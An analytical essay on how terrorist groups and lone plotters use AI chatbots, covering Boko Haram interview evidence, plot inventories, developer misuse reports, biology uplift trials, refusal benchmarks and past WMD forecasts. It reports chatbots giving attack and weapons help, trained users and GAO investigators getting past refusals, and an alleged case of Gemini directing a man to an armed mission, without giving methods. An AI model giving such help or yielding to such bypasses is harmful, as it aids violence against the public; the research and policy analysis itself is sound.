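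In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study based on interviews with former members of ISWAP and its rival JAS, the two factions of Boko Haram. The interviewees said the groups regularly used chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and build bombs. If they are right, ISWAP had already been using AI in its operations for a year or more when outside observers thought it was using AI to edit videos.

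### Boko Haram's AI units

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 former members of an ISIS-backed group, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and told France 24 that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

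Both factions had set up specialist AI teams of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The teams questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions up. Former members said the tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

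Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State trained ISWAP members to use AI chatbots between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, and contacts abroad helped pay for subscriptions. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts. The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users sometimes got round the refusals.

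On this account, both factions reached routine use quickly. The first training took place around 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of the use that Juelich documents dates from 2024. Neither the Islamic State nor Hezbollah armed its drones as fast. The speed is not very surprising, since anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. More surprisingly, the factions created new units and new rules about access, which using a chatbot doesn't require, so their leaders must have thought the tool was worth some disruption.

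The factions' reported AI use remained conventional and did not extend to weapons of mass destruction. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and Juelich treats this as a warning. But nobody has established how serious the interest was, and ADF Magazine notes that neither faction had been able to acquire CBRN weapons. At most, this is another case of interest in such weapons that had not led to possession, in a group that already had AI teams.

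### When the interviews took place

Press accounts give at least three different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 reports that the latest took place in mid-2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, The New York Times, as excerpted on the link blog skybrian, reported nearly 60 interviews over the past year.

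The earliest dates given for the interviews probably refer to the events that the interviewees described. The study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and one interviewee could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report based on an interview with Juelich. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Most of the interviews most likely took place in 2025 and some in 2026, although France 24's date does not fit with that.

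The dates of use matter more for estimating present risk. The former members described chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026 and had different safeguards. AI companies say that their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, which ASIS International considers debatable. A similar group today could therefore find it harder to get help than the testimony suggests, but any help it got could be better.

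### What the chatbots added

When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP's motorcycle attacks stalled. Former members said they had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and had asked a chatbot how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder. The group then used the technique in an attack.

A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But the motorcycle training still involved a lot of trial and error. ISWAP got the idea from a film and advice from a chatbot, and its riders then had to learn by practising, as Kenney's distinction between technical knowledge and practical know-how would predict. An experienced rider could have given the same advice, or perhaps better, but ISWAP may not have had one, and the chatbot was available at once.

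A former JAS commander made a more serious claim, crediting AI with more powerful explosions. Boko Haram had been fighting for well over a decade and already knew how to make bombs, so the chatbot would have been improving an existing skill. Nobody has published a comparison of the factions' bombs before and after they began using AI, which would help test his claim.

In a third example, a former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said AI had taught them that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Smaller, better-coordinated units are a standard subject of military training, so a manual or a visiting instructor could have taught the same lesson.

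Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that could not otherwise have happened. She told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions to what the internet and experienced commanders already provided. One former member said users could ask by voice, which would help people who read poorly. This is a plausible advantage over a search engine, particularly for a unit in the bush with a captured weapon that nobody recognises.

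In a stronger passage quoted by ASIS International, the study argues that several improvements together enabled coordinated drone attacks on multiple sites. Some former members said that AI helped them make better armed drones. But the Islamic State's drone trainers arrived in late 2024, around the time of much of the reported AI use. The AI lessons and the human instructors came through the same network, and it is hard to separate their effects using interviews.

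In interviews, former members of an armed group may exaggerate what they knew, tell a researcher what seems to interest her, or shift some of the responsibility for a bomb to AI. The people interviewed for this study were also recalling events from a year or more earlier. In *The handler was the app*, the former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram points out that the study relies on testimony, without server logs or forensic evidence, and does not prove that the fighters became measurably more lethal.

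The accounts are more credible because members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, described similar units. The motorcycle story also includes 18 deaths, which someone boasting about AI would have had little reason to invent. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. The evidence is enough to conclude that both factions used chatbots in their operations and put people in charge of that work. It is much weaker on how often they used them, and it cannot show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

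Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" that strengthens capabilities a group already has, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). This description fits the Nigerian evidence better than the idea that AI creates a new kind of terrorism. It also implies that the gain from AI depends on the user's existing capabilities, so the study is a poor guide to how much AI helps people acting alone.

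### Inventories of plots

Most of the evidence about lone attackers and small cells comes from lists of plots in which investigators found some use of AI. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, or one every two months over about 22 months. It also analyses twelve violent plots supported by chatbots, one of which may date from before 2025. The paper excludes people who used AI only for propaganda.

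In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own worldwide database for the news site Militant Wire and found that plotters used chatbots to learn about subjects such as explosives and operational security, to create images of a planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. The database includes both completed attacks and foiled plots, according to the Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

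The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. Ingram reports that its tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker is broader than ICCT's list, both in geography and because it includes mass violence as well as terrorism. The death count covers all deaths in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, including any that would have happened without it.

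The share of plots carried out would be easy to calculate from such lists but hard to interpret, as five cases that have attracted attention show.

| Case | Reported role of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT helped with planning | Carried out |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A chatbot helped with planning | Carried out |
| Miami, September 2025 | Gemini allegedly gave a man his mission | No attack |
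| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT answered questions about explosive devices | Carried out |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Police allege AI use in possible planning | Arrest before any attack |

Three of the five cases (60%) ended in an attack, but those three are well known partly because the attacks took place. The CBRN counts have the same bias. The five cases don't include anyone who asked a chatbot for help and then lost interest.

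Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, reportedly used ChatGPT in planning the attack, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*. He was a US Army special forces soldier who presumably knew more than most people about explosives and how to learn about them, so a search engine would probably have been enough for him. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* mentions the Las Vegas case together with a school stabbing in Finland. A chatbot may have helped the Finnish attacker organise his thoughts or strengthened his resolve, but a knife attack needs no technical advice.

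Two accounts describe the use of ChatGPT in the Delhi case, in which a car exploded near the city's Red Fort in November 2025. They may well rest on the same investigation, so they should not count as independent confirmation. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. India's National Investigation Agency stated in a May 2026 charge sheet, cited by CSIS, that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket device.

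At least some of what the accused wanted was evidently on YouTube. The reported questions also concerned a rocket, while the attack used a car, so the answers may have contributed little to the bomb that exploded. Under a strict rule that a plan made with the chatbot must have led to the attack, the case might not count as operational use. Most inventories would still include it because the case file mentions AI.

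Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They alleged that the suspect had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". That could mean a single question or a detailed tactical conversation, and there is no way yet to judge whether the AI use mattered.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that he believed was carrying a robot body for Gemini, Google's chatbot. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later. A lawsuit by his father alleges that Gemini gave him the mission. Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and referred him to a crisis line. As of July 2026 the lawsuit was open and its claims were unproven. If the allegation is true, a search engine or manual would not have been a substitute,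 because Gavalas had no plan for them to help with. AI would have raised the number of attempts rather than the success rate. But he belonged to no movement and had no political aim, so his case is weak evidence about terrorist groups.

### Why a rising count proves little

Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise in 2025. Two things could produce such a rise even if chatbots gave no help to anyone.

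Reports of AI use by plotters can rise simply because more people are using AI. Suppose 100 extremists plot attacks every year and 20 of them succeed. If 10% of them use chatbots in the first year and 40% in the second, in line with the general public, the number of recorded plots involving AI would grow from ten to 40, and the number of successful attacks involving AI from two to eight, even though the total number of attacks had not changed.

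Reports of AI use by terrorists can also increase because the subject gets more attention. Once investigators know to look for chatbot records, they find more of them, and a journalist is more likely to report that a suspect used ChatGPT than that he used a search engine. Some use never becomes public, since police do not publish everything they find on a phone, and a model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no records with a company. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

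To judge whether AI helps plotters, it would be useful to compare those who used it with similar plotters who did not. If the AI users carried out more of their plans or killed more people, that would be some evidence that AI had helped, though more determined plotters might also be more likely to use every tool available. The three inventories don't allow this comparison because each includes only cases involving AI.

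CSIS expects AI to make low-level actors modestly more competent. Much of the information they want is already online, and chatbots mainly organise it faster and adapt it to the person asking. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which better information does not fix. The cases above fit this forecast better than one of sophisticated attacks by amateurs. Small gains could still matter where attackers are already close to succeeding.

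### What developers detect

AI companies can see conversations that never reach a court or a researcher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, one of the chatbots that the former Boko Haram members named. The report's introduction lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals among those it caught. The list does not include terrorist groups, and the chapters on weapons and biology name none.

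The weapons chapter has six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most involved people working for a defence industry or hoping to sell to one, including a small Russian freelance team building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic does not think this team was a state body, but that does not make it a terrorist group.

The most relevant case is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for three missile and rocket programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It does not name the group behind the cell, although the Houthis control most of northern Yemen and have a large missile force. Anthropic's safeguards blocked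 many but not all of the cell's requests.

The cell had used AI to develop a weapon but had not reached operational use. Its alternatives to AI also differed from a lone plotter's, because it used Claude in place of software engineers, who are harder to replace than a manual. But the cell already had hardware and expertise, and if it belonged to the Houthis, who have Iranian help, AI may have saved it time and skilled labour on work it could have done in other ways. The ban on its accounts may not have ended the effort, since the cell had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

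The five biological cases involved working scientists, most of whom were doing research connected with state programmes, on subjects that could be useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so the cases don't belong in the same count as the biological weapons efforts of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical, partly because safeguards had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In another, a researcher used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, which saved time, though the researcher could presumably have written it without AI.

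Anthropic's report names no terrorist group, but this is weak evidence that none used Claude during these months. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and says that they are not typical. The report might therefore omit a dangerous would-be attacker who asked an ordinary question about bombs. It also covers only Anthropic's models, and a user whom Claude refuses can go to another company. Careless users are also easier to detect. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, while skilled ones disguise their purpose.

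The report also does not contradict the former Boko Haram members' accounts, because nearly all the AI use they described took place before December 2025, when the report's coverage begins.

Inventories of plots don't show how many people asked a chatbot for help with an attack and went no further. AI companies could in principle count them, but they would need to know which users the police later connected with violence, and police and intelligence agencies hold that information. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, has proposed a centre where government officials and company representatives could share such information to assess threats, according to the Washington Examiner. The centre could also produce the first real estimate of how often a dangerous question to a chatbot leads to an attack. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous question, since novelists,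 students and frightened people ask many of the same things.

### The Islamic State's guidance on AI

Public writing about AI by Islamic State supporters suggests less capable use than the Nigerian interviews do. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups discussing on messaging channels how to use AI. This fits the gap between talk and skill that Broekaert and Clarke found on an Islamic State server. Such supporters' guidance is likely to be shallow, because the people who write it may never have tried what they recommend.

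The AI training that terrorist groups are publicly known to have organised was mostly about media. According to CSIS, ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, has reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda arm since 2023, and has made news bulletins with synthetic presenters after attacks. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered workshops on AI-made visual propaganda and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. The Islamic State published propaganda in many languages long before chatbots, so none of this required AI. AI replaced translators, presenters and designers, which saves money and lets a small team produce more. CSIS adds that most propaganda fails to persuade people however it is made.

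Juelich's interviewees described practical, in-person training with foreign instructors, laptops and follow-up help. This is compatible with what appeared in public channels, and Kenney's account of terrorist learning would predict both. The dates also fit, since the courses for ISIS-K's propaganda arm and the first sessions in Nigeria both go back to about 2023. Researchers who watched only the public channels would have seen the weaker part of the effort.

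Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached the Islamic State's other affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills among its branches. This is plausible, since drone skills have spread between branches. But no comparable interviews exist for another affiliate, and ISWAP is one of the Islamic State's strongest branches. Branches with fewer people or worse internet access may have received the same training and done much less with it.

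## Controlled tests of how much AI helps a novice

Former members of Boko Haram said chatbots had improved attacks, but nobody can test how those attacks would have gone without chatbots. Researchers can make that comparison with volunteers by setting everyone the same task and giving some an AI system while the others have only the internet. The difference in results is called uplift.

Researchers have to choose at random which volunteers get the AI. If the volunteers chose, those who picked the AI might also be more curious or better with their hands, and their success would look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to measure. The comparison group keeps internet access because a plotter would have it anyway.

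### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest such trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological subjects, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

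The trial randomly assigned 77 novices to a group with access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher or written instructions. The models ran without the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests, so refusals probably explain little of the outcome.

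The five tasks resembled stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the volunteers used low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The main measure, set in advance, was whether a volunteer completed all three "core" tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time.

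| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. There were only nine successes, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. A very large effect is still unlikely. The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had made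 predictions.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap, in keeping cells alive, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same gap passed the threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but testing several tasks in two sets of people will sometimes produce one such result by chance.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step of a task. In a model based on the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

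After seeing the data, the researchers chose another model, which pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on the core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, with a wide margin of error. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, that would mean about two more successes per hundred.

### Larger gains at a computer

The results looked very different when novices worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The participants answered hard biology questions and did design and programming exercises, some taking up to 13 hours. They used models of much the same generation as Active Site's volunteers did.

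Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; correct answers were about three and a half times as common with AI. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls both randomised trials. This is only partly true of the Scale AI study. Six of its eight tests used ten people without a science background, who switched between AI and no AI in a fixed order. The study randomly assigned only the other 47 participants, who did the programming exercises. The gap in accuracy is probably too large for the fixed order to explain, but ten people is a small sample to generalise from.

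In one exercise, the AI group had no advantage. Everyone received the research paper that contained the key to the problem, and people without AI scored 58% against 53% for those with it. Zhang and colleagues think that the paper removed the need to search, which is where AI would have helped. If so, much of the uplift in the other tests came from finding the right information quickly. (The researchers had also left out part of the instructions for this exercise by accident.)

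Results from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also suggest that AI helps most with the written part of the work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory work has since confirmed that procedures written by AI can be carried out. However, a novice with a workable procedure may still be unable to carry it out, and most of Active Site's volunteers failed at the laboratory work.

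*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day bench exercise with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the pilot cannot show what either group would have achieved alone.

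Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish "real uplift", an increase in what a person can do in a laboratory, from an increase in what the person knows. The difference showed in an early version of their setup, when a chatbot that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for why AI helped much more on a screen than in a laboratory. A chatbot can describe a healthy cell culture, but a novice still has to recognise one and handle it without contaminating it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, and a video can show movements that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

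The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation neatly. AI helped most with keeping cells alive, where it should have helped least because the task depends heavily on practised technique. More than half of the volunteers who had only the internet also managed that task. The AI group did no better at assembling DNA, even though that task starts with choices a person can make on a screen. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials.

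In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the volunteers' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This is consistent with the computer study, in which novices got about five in six answers wrong even with AI.

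The reason novices struggled matters for forecasts. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better chatbots would help only slowly. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models may already have removed some of the barrier, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

This analysis is the closest thing to a repeat of the trial with current models. No new laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 5.2% figure is for AI systems more than a year old. A novice with today's models would probably do somewhat better, but nobody has measured how much.

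Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, and that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since many novices learned one such skill in a few weeks. But 144 of the 153 volunteers did not complete the core tasks, even with a free laboratory and harmless materials. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed despite their scientific training, so basic skill does not remove every barrier.

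More trials would help settle this, but they are slow to run. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, who worked on it and wrote about it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while the volunteers were in the laboratory. Righetti recommends a trial every six months, and Active Site intends to repeat its own. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (October 2026) announced a grant to study how well scores on computer tests predict real laboratory ability.

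### What chatbots will provide

Terrorists use guns, vehicles and bombs far more often than biological weapons, but no published trial has measured how much AI helps a novice plan one of these more common attacks. The available tests check only whether a chatbot will give dangerous help.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced a benchmark of 27 models in July. The organisation graded almost 2,500 answers to requests that a terrorist might make. About a third gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57% were full refusals. The remaining tenth or so neither refused nor added much.

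Some accounts apply the "third" to models instead of answers, probably because of another result from the same test. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the benchmark written for the Combating Terrorism Center, reports that nine of the 27 models, also a third, gave at least one accurate and detailed answer about weapons such as explosives or chemical agents. This differs from the share of answers because a model counts among the nine if it gave one such answer, even if it refused everything else.

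The overall figure also depends on which models the testers chose. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only four were closed models, which people use through the developer's service, as with ChatGPT and Gemini, the chatbots named in most of the known plots. Two of the open models were altered copies whose safety training someone had removed, and they answered nearly everything. Leaving them out would lower the share of helpful answers by at most about five percentage points. The overall figure of a third is therefore a poor estimate of what a ChatGPT user would get.

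Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because the benchmark covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, and each test was one question in English with no follow-up, whereas real users can hold a longer conversation. But the answers were graded on how much they added to what a competent person could collect from public sources in a similar time. Nobody tried to use them, so the benchmark measures uplift in information rather than in what a person can do, which the laboratory trials measured.

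Researchers tested more than 130 models in a second round in October, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This standard is demanding, since a model that answers just one in 200 such requests would fail a test containing 200 of them 63% of the time. It makes sense for a developer, because one answer may be all an attacker needs, but the failure rate is a poor measure of how often a model helps.

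In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had its own staff seek help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most popular chatbots. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the report GAO released that November, all four produced information for attacks that GAO judged feasible after its own research and interviews with experts. Each took less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every test, but the investigators always got past them.

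GAO found that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled a plan in hours that GAO thinks would otherwise take weeks or months. No second team worked without AI, so the time saved is only GAO's judgement. The testers were also professional investigators with time to persist. They succeeded all four times, which shows that such people can get help but not how often an ordinary plotter would.

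### What the tests leave out

Active Site's volunteers had several advantages over a real plotter. The trial gave them a working laboratory and free supplies because it was testing skill, not the ability to set up in secret. They could also practise openly for eight weeks, whereas a plotter who practises risks arrest.

In other ways the volunteers were worse off. They worked for hourly pay and could leave whenever they liked, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions to count as finishing, while Aum's members kept trying for years. Active Site also allowed no collaboration, whereas Boko Haram's factions reportedly had whole teams working with AI. The volunteers had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the chatbot.

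These differences affect the success rate of both groups, so not all of them change the uplift. Secrecy probably makes AI more valuable, because a plotter who is afraid to ask a teacher can still ask a chatbot. AI is probably less valuable to a rich group, which can hire an expert. Active Site's volunteers could not ask anyone for help, even online, so the trial resembles an isolated individual's situation more than an organisation's.

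*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices and will become dangerous sooner, and that future studies should imitate realistic attackers. The 2001 anthrax letters support the concern about experts, if investigators were right to blame a government scientist. Righetti agrees that trials with experts are needed, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

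Motive is the hardest thing to reproduce in a controlled test. A trial gives every participant a goal, and a benchmark uses requests that real people may never make. Both can show that help is available, but not whether people with violent aims seek it out. *Guardrails Under Test* describes adoption as a psychological and organisational process that has been slow in the wider economy, and expresses doubt that terrorist groups are any more agile. Boko Haram's factions seem to have been, but they had foreign trainers and leaders willing to create new units, which a lone plotter with the same chatbot lacks.

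## Past forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction

A laboratory trial can show what a novice achieves with help, but not how many people will attempt an attack, so governments have often relied on expert judgement to estimate that. Between 2004 and 2018, several prominent people gave a probability and a deadline for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and those deadlines have now passed. WMD covers the same four kinds of weapon as CBRN but also implies a great many deaths, and that difference affects which forecasts turned out to be right.

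### What the experts predicted

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, made the best-known forecast. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was "more likely than not in the decade ahead" if governments kept doing what they were doing. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen by the end of 2014. In a 2018 article, also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison reported losing the bets and put the odds of an attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher.

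Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, put the combined risk of a WMD attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He did not explain how he got these numbers, and warned against compounding the answers for the four kinds of weapon because the risks are not independent. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Johns Hopkins University review, found no combination of averages or medians that produces Lugar's figures. But compounding the medians as if the risks were independent comes close, giving 48% and 67%. If the risks overlap, the five-year figure should be between 25%, the highest median for a single weapon, and 48%.

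In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent gave a similar warning. According to The Washington Times (2008), the commission thought it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the commission's report, at over 100 pages, did not explain the estimate beyond mentioning conversations with many experts.

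These forecasts were not independent. Allison was one of Lugar's 85 respondents, and *World at Risk* (Graham, Talent and colleagues, 2009) lists him among the commission's authors. His Washington Times article, *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, also cites Lugar's average in support of his own view. It reports a higher estimate from Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year.

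Later forecasts concentrated on biology. In *Pandemic series* (2016), on the prediction-pooling website Metaculus, 81 users gave a 32% chance to an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020. Users also gave a 29% chance to a terrorist group reportedly obtaining a viable sample of a biological weapon, and 5% to an attack on crops or livestock. The forecast for another Metaculus question, *Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in US by 2020?* (2016), was 15%. None of the four events happened. Users also gave a 15% chance to a "devastating" attack by 2025, in the same series. That didn't happen either, though Metaculus had not formally settled the question by late 2024.

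In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a $400 bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to UnHerd, Rees would win if a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident) that began by the end of 2020 caused a million casualties within six months.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, nuclear terrorism | End of 2014 | Over 50% | No attack |
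| Lugar, any of four kinds of WMD attack | 2010 | Up to 50% | No attack on the scale described |
| Lugar, the same | 2015 | Up to 70% | No attack on the scale described |
| Garwin, nuclear explosion in a US or European city | Every year from 2007 | 20% a year | None in more than 19 years |
| Graham-Talent commission, WMD terrorism | End of 2013 | Over 50% | Small attacks only |
| Metaculus, engineered virus attack | 2020 | 32% | No attack |
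| Rees, a million casualties | Event starting by the end of 2020 | None stated | Disputed |
| Allison, second forecast | End of 2024 | At least 51% | No attack |

### How definitions decide the score

People attacked with CBRN agents throughout these years, so some of the forecasts came true if read broadly enough. START's list has 12 attacks in 2010 alone, most of them in Afghanistan. If WMD means any weapon containing a CBRN agent, the commission's forecast came true about four years early.

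The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* describes the prediction more narrowly, as one about biological or nuclear weapons. The forecast failed if judged by the mass-casualty attack its readers had in mind. The letters containing ricin that Americans mailed to President Obama in 2013 could technically count as a biological attack, because the treaty banning biological weapons also covers toxins, but they killed no one.

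Lugar worded his questions more carefully, asking about a "major" biological or chemical attack with "numerous fatalities", and about a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) affecting a major portion of a city. The small radiological attack that START records in 2009 therefore doesn't count. The chlorine truck bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 are harder to classify because some of them killed people, but the explosives caused most of the deaths. Booker and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks Lugar asked about has occurred. They also write of nearly twenty years without chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events, which is true only of events on the scale that Lugar described.

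In *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, written about 2005, Bale and Ackerman called "weapons of mass destruction" a misleading category and noted that policymakers sometimes exploit loose definitions to support an agenda.

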